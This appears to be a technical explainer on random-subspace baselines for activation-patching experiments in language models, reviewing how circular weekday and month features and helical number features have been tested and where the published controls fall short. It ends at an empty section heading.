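# Random-Subspace Baselines for Causal Interventions on Circular and Helical Features

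## Circles, helices and the subspaces that contain them

A random-subspace baseline is a control experiment in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers have found that some concepts lie along simple curves in language models' internal activations, with the days of the week around a circle and the integers along a helix. To test whether a model computes with such a curve or only contains it, they overwrite part of the model's internal state and measure how its answer changes. The baseline repeats the overwriting on an equally large part of the state, chosen at random, to show how large an effect an arbitrary choice would have.

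### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of d numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the arithmetic of one layer as

h^l = h^(l−1) + a^l + m^l

Here h^l is the vector at one token position after layer l. The term a^l is the output of the layer's attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and m^l is the output of its multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time. Each layer adds its outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. An activation is the value of this sum at one layer and one position. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the models studied in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), an activation has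 896 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

### Patching a whole activation

The standard way to test what an activation contributes is to swap it for another one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs. The model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" while the experimenter stores its activations. It then processes "The Colosseum is in" and gives its ordinary answer, "Rome". In the third run, it processes the Colosseum prompt with one activation overwritten by its stored counterpart. If the answer changes to "Paris", the overwritten activation carried something that matters for the choice between the two cities. The run that supplies the activation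 is the source run, with activation h_s, and the run that receives it is the base run, with activation h_b. Whole-state patching replaces all d numbers in the activation at one site.

This kind of patch can only locate what differs between the prompts. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark, so the experiment can't identify the parts of the model that handle English or recognise that the sentence is about a place, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

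To measure the movement, Zhang and Nanda subtract one logit from another, LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome), and then rescale:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_source − LD_base)

Suppose this difference is −4 in the Colosseum run, 4 in the Eiffel Tower run and 2 after the patch. The effect is then 6/8, or 0.75, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the full behaviour of the source run. Papers on circles and helices use "logit difference" more loosely. Kantamneni and Tegmark take a single answer and subtract its logit in the unpatched run from its logit in the patched run. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) compares the original answer with the target answer, so a more negative number means a stronger intervention. Raw values from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

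The logit difference can rise even when a patch adds no information about Paris. A base run usually gives its own answer a high logit, and a patch that simply damages the model pulls all the logits closer together, which reduces the base answer's lead. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits. A random-subspace baseline is another check, provided that the random patch disturbs the activation about as much as the patch under test.

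The experimenter can also insert the average over the task's prompts instead of a value from another run. This is called mean ablation, and it removes whatever distinguishes one prompt from the next. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled than inserting zeros, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Patching tests whether the patched part is sufficient to produce the source answer in that context, while ablation tests whether the ablated part is necessary for the answer. Neither result implies the other, because the same information may also be stored elsewhere in the model.

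### Patching part of an activation

A circle of weekdays takes up very little of an activation, so a test of the circle has to leave the rest alone or treat it separately. Let P be a matrix with d rows and k columns, where the columns are unit vectors at right angles to one another. The columns span a k-dimensional subspace, and P is an orthonormal basis for it. Multiplying Pᵀ by h gives k coordinates, one for each column. Multiplying again by P turns these coordinates back into a vector of d numbers, PPᵀh, which is the projection of h onto the subspace: the part of h that lies inside it. Subspace patching swaps only this part:

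h_patched = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

For example, with d = 3 and k = 2, let the base activation be (1, 2, 1), the source activation be (3, 7, 1), and the columns of P be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8).

1. The difference h_s − h_b is (2, 5, 0).
2. Its coordinates in the subspace are 2 along the first column and 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3 along the second.
3. Converted back to three numbers, the part of the difference inside the subspace is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1.8, 2.4).
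4. Adding this to the base activation gives (3, 3.8, 3.4).

The patched vector has the source's coordinates inside the plane, 3 and 5, and the base's coordinate, 1, along the direction perpendicular to the plane, (0, 0.8, −0.6). Its third entry is 3.4, even though that entry was 1 in both runs. A subspace patch can therefore produce an activation unlike either of the two it came from.

When k equals d, PPᵀ leaves every vector unchanged and the formula returns h_s, which is whole-state patching again. Patching a single neuron is the case where P has one column that points along a coordinate axis. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses this relation to describe many forms of patching in the same way. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give two necessary conditions for patching along a single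 direction v to work. The two runs must differ along v, since otherwise the patch changes nothing, and later layers must respond to changes along v.

### Why a curve fits inside a flat space

Every point on a circle has the form c + r cos(θ)u + r sin(θ)v, where c is the centre, r is the radius, and u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. In a space of any dimension, the circle lies in the plane through c spanned by u and v. The patching formula uses only the difference between two activations, so c cancels and the circle need not be centred at the origin.

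Helices need a little more room. Kantamneni and Tegmark model the activation for a number a as a matrix C times a list of simple functions of a:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T_m), sin(2πa/T_m)]

With one period, the curve is an ordinary helix, a circle stretched out along a line. With m periods, the list has 2m + 1 entries, so every point on the curve is a combination of the 2m + 1 columns of C and lies in a subspace of at most 2m + 1 dimensions. Their fullest version has periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, which gives at most nine dimensions. The points for integers span only eight, because sin(2πa/2) is zero at every whole number.

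When papers describe such a representation as non-linear, the word refers to the curve, which lies in an ordinary linear subspace. Because the term has caused some confusion, Engels and colleagues added a footnote explaining that their features are linear in that a low-dimensional linear subspace contains them, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

The same paper defines what makes a feature truly multidimensional. A feature of dimension f is a function that assigns a vector of f numbers to each input in a set, such as each prompt that contains a weekday. It is reducible if some rotation and shift splits those numbers into two groups that are either statistically independent, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent in this way, while dog breeds, each with its own direction, would never be active together.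 A feature is multidimensional if no rotation and shift can split it in either way. A circle qualifies because its coordinates constrain each other at every rotation. For example, y must be zero where x is at its maximum. Real activations satisfy such conditions only roughly, so Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility, partly by the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. They also concede that the definition is purely statistical. It describes how activations are distributed, so a feature could meet it without affecting the output.

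### Four ways to choose the subspace

P is the only part of the patching formula that the experimenter chooses; the rest comes from the model. The published methods differ in how much information they use to choose P.

A random subspace is chosen using only d, the dimension of the activation space, and k, the dimension of the subspace. On average it contains k/d of the variance of the activations, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) notes for its own random control. For a plane in Qwen2.5-0.5B, this is 2/896, or about 0.2 per cent.

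Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the activations but no labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variance orthogonal to those already found. P consists of the top k directions. The result depends heavily on the prompts. If the prompts differ mainly in the weekday they mention, the leading directions will mostly reflect the weekday.

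Fitting to labels uses the concept's values as well as the activations. Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to map each activation to the point on a unit circle that represents its day or month. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran their regression in the opposite direction, from the number to the activation. Both first used PCA to reduce the activations, to five dimensions for the circle and a hundred for the helix. The fitted circle therefore lies within the five leading principal components, so comparing it with all five compares a subspace with a larger space that contains it. A formula with enough terms may also fit anything. To check for this, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to the numbers in a shuffled order and found that the shuffled version had no causal relevance.

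Distributed alignment search (DAS) also uses the patched model's output. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) rotate the activation into a new set of axes, overwrite k of the rotated coordinates with those from the source run, and rotate back. Keeping the model's weights frozen, they then adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the patched model gives the output that a hypothesis about its algorithm predicts. The experimenter still has to pick k, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns the size of the subspace too.

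Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that probes and DAS belong in different categories, although textbooks would group them together because both use labels. A probe fits the activations, whereas DAS fits the effect of the intervention, which is also what the experimenter later reports. Geiger and colleagues had already tried DAS on an untrained network with random weights, which performed its task at chance. In small networks, DAS did not raise the share of patches with the desired outcome above chance, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A search through enough dimensions can therefore find a usable direction even in a network that has learned nothing.

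### Which comparison answers which question

Claims that a model "uses" a circle tend to conflate three separate questions, and a result that settles one may provide no evidence about the others.

The random-subspace baseline tests whether a subspace is special by comparing it with random ones, using the same k, the same prompts and the same treatment of everything outside the subspace. If random subspaces do as well, the effect comes from overwriting k dimensions and not from the circle. If the chosen subspace does clearly better, that rules out this explanation but leaves most others open. In the study of prior-data fitted networks, for example, high variance alone was enough to beat the random baseline by a wide margin. The study used a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data and has 192-dimensional activations. The 64 directions of highest variance carried 59 to 95 per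 cent of the full patch's effect at one depth and 77 to 96 per cent at another. Random subspaces of the same size carried 6 to 39 per cent, and the 64 directions of lowest variance carried at most 2 per cent. The high-variance subspace dominated just as strongly when the researchers scrambled the target values in one dataset so that they bore no relation to the inputs.

A fitted circle or helix should be compared with the best-known linear subspace of equal dimension, usually PCA with the same k. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare a helix with 2m + 1 terms to the first 2m + 1 principal components. Whole-state patching is a useful reference because it shows the effect of the complete activation at that site without any choice of P. A circle may well outperform random planes but do worse than the top two principal components. The model would then depend on something in that region of its activations,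 but the labels and the circular formula would have added nothing that variance did not already supply. PCA does not search for the most effective subspace, so outperforming it shows only that the circle or helix is better than the best alternative tried so far.

Neither baseline tests whether the curve inside the subspace matters or only the subspace itself. Suppose the seven weekdays sit at the corners of a heptagon in some plane. Copying the plane's two coordinates from a Tuesday prompt into a Monday prompt moves the activation to Tuesday's corner, whether one draws a circle, a heptagon or a seven-pointed star through the corners. A successful patch between existing values is therefore evidence only for the plane. To test the curve, the experimenter has to hold the plane fixed and vary the points within it, for example by inserting positions between two weekdays, or by moving from one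 day to another along the arc in one condition and straight across in the other. Fitting a rival curve, such as the polynomial that Kantamneni and Tegmark compare with their helix, is a less direct test. Each new formula has its own matrix C and therefore its own subspace, so a difference in effect could come from either the curve or the subspace.

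## Patching a fitted circle of days or months

Calendar questions are useful for testing circular representations because their answers wrap around, so three days after Saturday is Tuesday. In a paper that first appeared in 2024, Engels and colleagues used such questions in a patching experiment. To their knowledge, they were the first to find a circular representation of a concept that affects a language model's output.

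### The calendar task

The Weekdays task uses prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and the Months task uses prompts such as "Four months from January is". Each prompt begins with a short line introducing the arithmetic. Pairing seven starting days with durations of one to seven days gives 49 prompts, and pairing twelve starting months with durations of one to twelve months gives 144. The models are Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are both open.

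If the highest-scoring day or month name counts as the answer, Mistral gets 31 of the 49 weekday questions right and Llama gets 29. Of the 144 month questions, Mistral gets 125 right and Llama gets 143. Mistral fails on all seven prompts with a duration of seven days, and most of its weekday errors are one day too early. The patching experiments include the prompts that the models get wrong, so the correct answer to the original prompt does not always have the lead before patching.

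GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, also has circles of days and months in its activations, but its accuracy on both tasks is trivial. So a visible circle does not show that a model can do calendar arithmetic with it.

### From the activation to the circle and back

Engels and colleagues patch the residual stream at the token that names the day or month. At each layer, they first have to find a plane in which the days form a circle.

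1. They run PCA on the activations at this token across the task's prompts and keep the five leading directions. These form the rows of a matrix W, with 5 rows and, for Mistral, 4,096 columns. Multiplying W by an activation h gives five coordinates.
2. They assign each day a point on a circle of radius 1, circle(a) = (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)), with Monday as a = 0. Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). For months, 12 takes the place of 7.
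3. They find the matrix Q, with 2 rows and 5 columns, for which QWh comes closest to circle(a), in the sense that the sum of squared distances over all prompts is smallest. This is the circular probe.

Reducing the activations to five directions guards against overfitting. A probe on the full activation would have 4,096 weights for each circle coordinate and only 49 weekday prompts to fit, so it could match almost any assignment of days to points. With five weights per coordinate, the probe can produce a circle only if the activations already contain an approximate circle.

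To replace the prompt's day with another day a′, the experimenters insert

h* = h̄ + WᵀQ⁺(circle(a′) − QWh̄)

h̄ is the average activation over the task's prompts, and Q⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Q, which converts two circle coordinates back into five principal-component coordinates. The published equation has h̄ in place of QWh̄ inside the brackets, which can't be right because it subtracts a vector of 4,096 numbers from a vector of two. With the projected mean, the formula does what the text describes. Since WWᵀ and QQ⁺ are both identity matrices, multiplying h* by QW gives exactly circle(a′), so the new day can be decoded from the patched activation with the probe without error.

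This patch differs from an ordinary subspace patch in two ways. It uses only the source prompt's label, not its activation, so it inserts an ideal point on the circle rather than the point where the model represents that day. It also discards the base activation and sets everything outside the plane to its average value, so every prompt that receives "Friday" at a given layer receives the same vector. The Weekdays experiment therefore inserts only seven different vectors at each layer.

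Engels and colleagues added the averaging because the model also uses other parts of the activation to compute the answer. Changing only the circle had a weaker effect, so other parts of the activation at this token also hold usable information about the day. The averaging also removes any trace of the duration at this token, which could be there because "two days" comes before "Monday" in the prompt. The model can still read the duration from the duration's own token.

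### Results by layer, and the meaning of zero

Each prompt receives every other day or month in turn, which makes 49 × 6 = 294 patches for Weekdays and 144 × 11 = 1,584 for Months. Suppose the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and the patch inserts Friday. The original answer is Wednesday and the target answer is Sunday, so the logit difference is the logit of Wednesday minus the logit of Sunday. The measure is the average of this difference over all such patches. A negative average means the target answers have higher logits, on average, than the original answers.

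Engels and colleagues compare the circle patch with three other patches. The first replaces the activation's coordinates along the top five principal components with those from the source run. The second replaces the whole activation with the one from the source run, and the third replaces the whole activation with the task average.

Zero is a useful reference point for the task average. Suppose a patch removes all information about the day. For a given duration, the model then produces the same seven scores whichever day the prompt named. With a duration of two days, patching Friday into the Monday prompt contributes Wednesday's score minus Sunday's, and patching Monday into the Friday prompt contributes Sunday's score minus Wednesday's. All the differences cancel in pairs like this, so the average is zero. Damage unrelated to the inserted day can therefore eliminate the original answer's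 lead, but the average can fall below zero only if the patch favours the right target.

In the early layers, the circle patch had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation, in both models and on both tasks. Sometimes it had a larger effect than replacing the five principal components. The evidence was strongest for Weekdays. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt. After that, it is too late to overwrite the original token.

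Patching two coordinates out of 4,096 thus has nearly the same effect as patching the full activation, provided that the rest is a typical activation for this task. This condition matters because an average over weekday prompts still contains the information that the word is a weekday, so the circle only has to supply which weekday it is.

The error bars are probably too narrow. They are 96 per cent intervals from the standard formula, which treats the 294 weekday values as independent. But at an early layer, the patched run depends almost entirely on the inserted day and the duration, so there are only about 49 distinct runs, each used in six comparisons.

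### Why the circle can beat the components that contain it

The circle's plane lies inside the five leading principal components, so it is odd that patching the plane sometimes works better than patching all five. This may be because the two patches treat the rest of the activation differently. The circle patch changes two dimensions and replaces everything else with its average, while the PCA patch changes five dimensions and leaves everything else as it was, including any information about the original day.

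Suppose, for example, that the original answer's lead is the sum of 2 from the circle's plane, 0.5 from the other three principal components and 1 from the rest of the activation. Inserting the target day into a part reverses the sign of that part's contribution, averaging the part sets its contribution to zero, and leaving the part alone keeps its contribution unchanged.

| Intervention | Circle's plane | Other three components | Rest of the activation | Lead of the original answer |
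|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Whole activation from the source | −2 | −0.5 | −1 | −3.5 |
| Circle, everything else averaged | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Five components, rest unchanged | −2 | −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Circle, everything else unchanged | −2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Five components, rest averaged | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Whole activation averaged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lower scores are better in this example. When the circle patch averages the rest and the PCA patch leaves it unchanged, as in the experiment, the circle scores −2 and the five components score −1.5. The five components do better when both patches treat the rest the same way, scoring −2.5 against −2 if both average it and −1.5 against −0.5 if both leave it unchanged. A real network doesn't add up contributions so neatly, but the example shows that the published comparison doesn't establish whether the circle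 is a better subspace or its patch removes more of the original day. The inserted values also differ, since the circle patch uses ideal points and the PCA patch uses the source run's own coordinates.

The published comparisons do not include a fair baseline for the circle, which would be to patch the two leading principal components and average everything else. Neither the main text nor the appendices report results for a random plane.

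The lack of a random-plane baseline matters less here than it would in most patching experiments. Points inserted into an arbitrary plane may favour some answers over others, but there is no reason for them to favour the correct target each time, so the expected average is close to zero. The spread around that average is unknown, as is how well a random plane within the five leading components would perform. Those components hold much of the information about the day, so planes inside them would be a much stricter baseline than planes drawn from all 4,096 dimensions.

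### A plane found without the labels

The circular probe uses the names of the days to find its plane, so the fitting may be partly responsible for the circle. Engels and colleagues also obtained a plane from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They trained one with a dictionary of 65,536 directions on Mistral's layer 8, using more than a billion tokens of general text.

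A single direction can't reproduce a circle, so the researchers expected the dictionary to use many similar directions to represent it. To find these groups, they linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 resulting clusters by eye and found one for the days of the week and one for the months. When they projected activations from the Weekdays task onto the plane of the weekday cluster, the days formed a clear circle. The dictionary was trained without the labels or the arithmetic prompts, although people looking for circles did pick the cluster.

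The circle is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the circular probe. However, a projection does not change anything in the model, so it is not evidence that later layers use this plane.

### Varying the point within the plane

Patches that insert only existing days or months cannot test the shape of the curve. Engels and colleagues therefore also kept the plane fixed and moved the inserted point within it, replacing circle(a′) in the patching formula with (r cos θ, r sin θ) for 21 radii from 0 to 2 and 100 angles. For each point, they patched layer 5 and recorded which day Mistral scored highest. They repeated the sweep for several durations. They conclude that Mistral represents the day as the angle.

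This is better evidence about the inside of the plane than any swap between existing days, but it doesn't single out the circle. Suppose that later layers compute the score of each answer g in the simplest possible way, as the dot product of the inserted point with some fixed vector of length w_g and angle φ_g:

score(g) = r w_g cos(θ − φ_g)

Doubling r doubles every score, so which answer scores highest depends only on θ. If the seven vectors have equal lengths and even spacing, each answer has the highest score in a wedge of about 51 degrees. A heptagon around the centre would cross the same wedges in the same order as a circle. A purely linear readout of two coordinates should therefore produce an angular code in the sweep, even if points at radius 1 have no special role.

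The experiments by Engels and colleagues support the claim that, at early layers, a plane in which the days form a circle is nearly sufficient to set the day, and the angle within the plane determines the answer. This differs slightly from their statement, in a summary for the ICLR conference, that "the circle is causal". They also argue that the circle is continuous, with points for times between two days.

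A claim about a circle calls for three comparisons. The comparison with random subspaces has only indirect support, from the sign of the effect. The comparison with a linear subspace of the same size is still open, because the PCA patch differs from the circle patch in both size and treatment. The sweep begins to address the third comparison, which concerns the shape of the curve, but shows only that the angle matters.

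### Removing and adding whole subspaces

A later study of the same model does include random controls. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, redesigned the autoencoder so that each dictionary entry is a group of directions instead of a single direction, and a concept that needs several dimensions can stay in one group. For Mistral's layer 8, they trained 4,096 groups of eight directions each.

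To choose a group for months, the researchers measured how well the size of each group's response separated month names from other words in ordinary text, and took the best one. They chose a group for weekdays the same way. They used separate prompts for the interventions. Each prompt states a fact and then begins to repeat it, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They measured the effect of an intervention by the total probability that the model gives to all weekday names, or all month names, as the next word.

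In the removal test, they subtracted the activation's projection onto the group's eight-dimensional subspace at the first mention of the name. The addition test uses prompts with an unrelated noun, such as "lamp" or "guitar", in place of the name. At that noun, they added a steering vector, which is the average of the group's contribution over month or weekday names in other sentences. The table gives the average probabilities, with the steering vector at twice its natural length.

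| Intervention | Month names | Weekday names |
|---|---|---|
| **Removal** | | |
| None | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Selected group | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Second-best group for the same concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Group for the other concept | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Random eight-dimensional subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Random vector of the same length as the removed part | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| **Addition** | | |
| None | 5.6% | 5.0% |
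| Selected group | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| Second-best group for the same concept | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| Group for the other concept | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| Random vector of the same length | 5.9% | 5.9% |

The random subspace alone would be a weak control for removal. Eight random dimensions out of 4,096 contain about 0.2 per cent of an activation's squared length on average, so removing them would barely affect a model's output, even if the model were sensitive to every larger disturbance. The random vector of matched length is a stronger control because it disturbs the activation as much as removing the month subspace does. The probability of a month name still doesn't fall.

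The group that ranked second among all 4,096 at picking out the same names is a more demanding comparison. Removing it had almost no effect. Being able to read a concept from a subspace is evidently a poor guide to whether changing it will alter the output.

The effect of addition also grows with the length of the vector. At its natural length, the month vector raises the probability of month names from 5.6 to 34.6 per cent. At four times that length, it raises the probability to 83.0 per cent, while a random vector of the same length reaches only 6.5 per cent. In sentences written for weekdays, the month vector at twice its natural length raises the probability of month names from 0.6 to 56.8 per cent, and that of weekday names only from 5.0 to 8.7 per cent.

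These controls convincingly answer the question about random subspaces for the category of months, but not for the circle. The measure adds up the probabilities of all twelve months, so a patch that turned every May into June would leave it unchanged. The steering vector is an average over the month names, and evenly spaced points on a circle average to its centre, so the vector mostly adds what the months have in common. This shared part is also what the circle patch leaves in place when it fills the rest of the activation with the task average.

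Dalili and Mahdavi also moved activations around the rings of days and months. This changed the probabilities of the individual day and month names, but they describe no random control for it.

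## Patching a fitted helix of numbers

Whole numbers allow a stricter test than weekdays because there are enough of them that a short formula can fail to fit. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared their fitted curve with principal components in the same number of dimensions. They studied how three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, solve problems such as "37+25=", with both numbers between 0 and 99. GPT-J correctly answers 80.5 per cent of the 10,000 possible problems, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent. They mostly analysed GPT-J because its simple multilayer perceptrons make single neurons easier to interpret.

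### Where the periods come from

A Fourier transform splits a sequence into waves of different periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on 360 consecutive numbers, recorded the activations after the first layer, and found strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Zhou, Fu and colleagues had already described such waves in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), and argued that the slow ones help the model estimate the size of the answer. The activations also have a straight component, since from 0 to 99 their position along the first principal component grows almost linearly with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a fourth period, 100, partly because that wave was large and partly because we write numbers in base ten.

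Waves alone are weak evidence that a model uses them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examines, including older word embeddings and even the raw frequencies of the tokens, but only some of those systems cleanly encode properties such as remainders. The peaks also depend on how many numbers are transformed. The period-2 wave appears with 360 numbers but not with 361, because a transform of an odd number of values has no component with a period of exactly 2. The case for the helix therefore depends on the interventions.

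### The nine terms at 37

With all four periods, the formula describes each number by one linear term and four pairs of waves. The values for 37 and 47 are:

| Term | At 37 | At 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 37 | 47 |
| Period 2, cosine and sine | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Period 5, cosine and sine | −0.81, 0.59 | −0.81, 0.59 |
| Period 10, cosine and sine | −0.31, −0.95 | −0.31, −0.95 |
| Period 100, cosine and sine | −0.68, 0.73 | −0.98, 0.19 |

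The six values for the three short periods depend only on the last digit, so they are the same for all numbers ending in 7. Only the linear term and the slow circle distinguish 37 from 47. A model with such a code might easily get the last digit right and the tens wrong, as GPT-J does. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent.

The period-2 sine is always zero, which leaves eight dimensions, and the helix varies little along one of them. The linear term and the period-100 sine have a correlation of −0.78 over the range 0 to 99, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the fitted directions for these two terms overlap. The other directions are roughly perpendicular.

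### Fitting the curve and inserting it

The fit and the patch take place at the token of the first number, a, separately for each layer.

1. PCA reduces the activations at this token from 4,096 numbers to 100 coordinates.
2. Linear regression predicts each of the 100 coordinates from the nine terms. This gives a matrix with 100 rows and nine columns.
3. Reversing the PCA turns it into the matrix C, with 4,096 rows and nine columns. Multiplying C by the terms for 37 gives helix(37), the point where the formula places that number.
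4. The model processes "12+25=", and the experimenters overwrite the activation at "12" with helix(37). They record how far the logit of 62, the answer to 37+25, rises above its value without the patch.

They average this rise over 100 pairs of problems, using only problems that the model answers correctly.

The second number in a problem adds no noise to the regression, because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The activation at "37" is the same in 37+25 and 37+80. Each layer therefore has only 100 distinct activations to fit, one for each number, and 100 coordinates can hold them without loss. Unlike in the weekday experiment, reducing the activations to 100 coordinates does not help prevent overfitting. The formula limits overfitting instead, because it has only nine coefficients to fit 100 values in each coordinate.

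### Comparisons at equal dimension

Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the formula with k periods, for k from 1 to 4, with four other patches. The first inserts the whole activation from the clean run, as a reference for the full effect. The second inserts only the first 2k + 1 principal components of that activation. The third, which they call a circle, uses the same waves without the linear term, and the fourth uses a polynomial with the terms a, a², ..., a²ᵏ⁺¹.

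At k = 4, the helix and PCA patches both have nine terms. If anything, the count favours PCA, since one of the helix's terms is always zero. As the paper describes them, both patches replace the entire activation with an approximation, so the helix gains no advantage from a different treatment of the rest of the activation. Such a difference was the main weakness of the calendar comparison.

The table shows GPT-J's results with all four periods, on addition and five other tasks. The task a // 5 is division by 5 with the remainder dropped, and the multiplication task uses only even numbers. Each score is the average rise in the logit of the right answer at the layer where that patch works best.

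| Task | Helix | PCA | Circle | Polynomial | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| a // 5 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| a mod 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

On addition, the helix achieves 86 per cent of the full effect and PCA 74 per cent. PCA is by definition the nine-dimensional approximation with the smallest squared error, so over the 100 numbers the helix must lie further from the true activations. Since the helix still does more to restore the answer, it must keep directions that later layers use for addition and drop directions that vary more but matter less.

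The linear term contributes little to the score on addition, which falls only from 7.21 to 6.83 without it. Most of the evidence therefore supports the waves, and little of it favors a helix over a set of circles. The circle with period 100 can substitute for much of the linear term, because the numbers from 0 to 99 go round it exactly once.

The polynomial is a weak baseline for addition because a polynomial of degree nine can change direction at most eight times, while a wave of period 10 does so every five numbers. Its low score shows that encoding a number's size smoothly is not enough. In a separate test, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997. But for sums below 100, adding two positions along the line landed nearest the right sum less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J gets more than 80 per cent of those problems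 right. A fairer baseline would have been four circles with other periods, such as 3, 7, 13 and 60, which could change direction as often as the published ones.

For each k, the researchers also chose the combination of periods with the largest patching effect. PCA involved no such selection, so the results for one, two or three periods are slightly biased towards the formulas. The bias disappears at k = 4 because only one combination is possible. The four candidate periods came mostly from the Fourier transform, not from patching results.

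### The same activation in different tasks

PCA beats the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. The gap on the equation is only 0.21, and the table gives no margins of error, but the other two gaps are larger. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the helix may leave out some structure in how the model represents numbers.

Except for the equation, every task begins with "Output ONLY a number." followed directly by a. The activation at a is therefore identical for addition and division, because nothing that distinguishes them has appeared yet. The helix's performance relative to PCA depends on how the rest of the model uses that activation. On a // 5, where the last digit matters less, the polynomial does as well as the helix.

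The multiplication task also puts the helix at a disadvantage. For even numbers, the period-2 cosine is always 1 and the sine is always 0, so neither distinguishes one number from another. The helix then has only seven varying terms, compared with nine principal components. This may explain part of the 1.49 gap, but nobody has run the comparison with seven components.

On the task *a* mod 2, patching in either the helix or the circle scores higher than patching in the whole activation. This can happen when the parts they leave out would have lowered the score, as Tanyel and Ayvaz show for subspace patches.

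### Held-out and shuffled numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted the curve to 80 per cent of the numbers and patched only with the remaining 20 per cent. The helix and the circle still outperformed PCA. To check whether the formula was too flexible, they fitted a helix to shuffled numbers, and that helix had no such effect. Both results appear in the appendix as plots, without numerical scores.

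The held-out test provides evidence about the curve, which swaps between existing weekdays could not do. The formula predicted the position of 37 from other numbers, whereas a table of memorised positions would have had no entry for it. Later layers could use the predicted position when it was inserted.

Such a prediction could also succeed without circles. If the model gave each last digit an arbitrary position and added a smooth trend for the number's size, the position of 37 would still be predictable from 27, 47 and its neighbours. Any arrangement of ten digits can be written as a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2, which takes nine dimensions apart from a constant. The helix uses five of these dimensions. Its success is therefore evidence that these five are most of what is needed for addition, which is a narrower claim than saying the model computes with circles.

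The shuffled fit is also a check on the measure. With 100 numbers in random order, eight varying terms would explain about 8 per cent of the variance by chance (8/99), so the inserted vectors stay close to the average activation. These vectors do not restore the answer, so the helix's score can't come merely from erasing the wrong number.

Scrambling the order changes the subspace and also puts each number in the wrong place, so this control is not a random-subspace baseline. Even the best possible subspace would fail if the experimenter inserted 81's position where 37's belonged. The study does not patch in a random subspace, but this matters little for addition, because PCA is a much harder baseline to beat than eight arbitrary dimensions out of 4,096.

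In another check, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with the single period 100 to all numbers that do not end in 3. They then projected the activations of 3, 13 and so on up to 93 onto the helix's subspace. The held-out numbers landed close to their expected positions, with 93 between 89 and 95. The researchers take this as evidence of a continuous curve, though the check covers only the activations and not how the model uses them.

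The patching results also held at the token of the second number, b, and in the other two models, Pythia and Llama. In both, the helix and circle outperformed the other fits for most values of k. Pythia's best sets of periods were {100}, then {10, 100}, then {5, 10, 100}.

### The subspace and the curve

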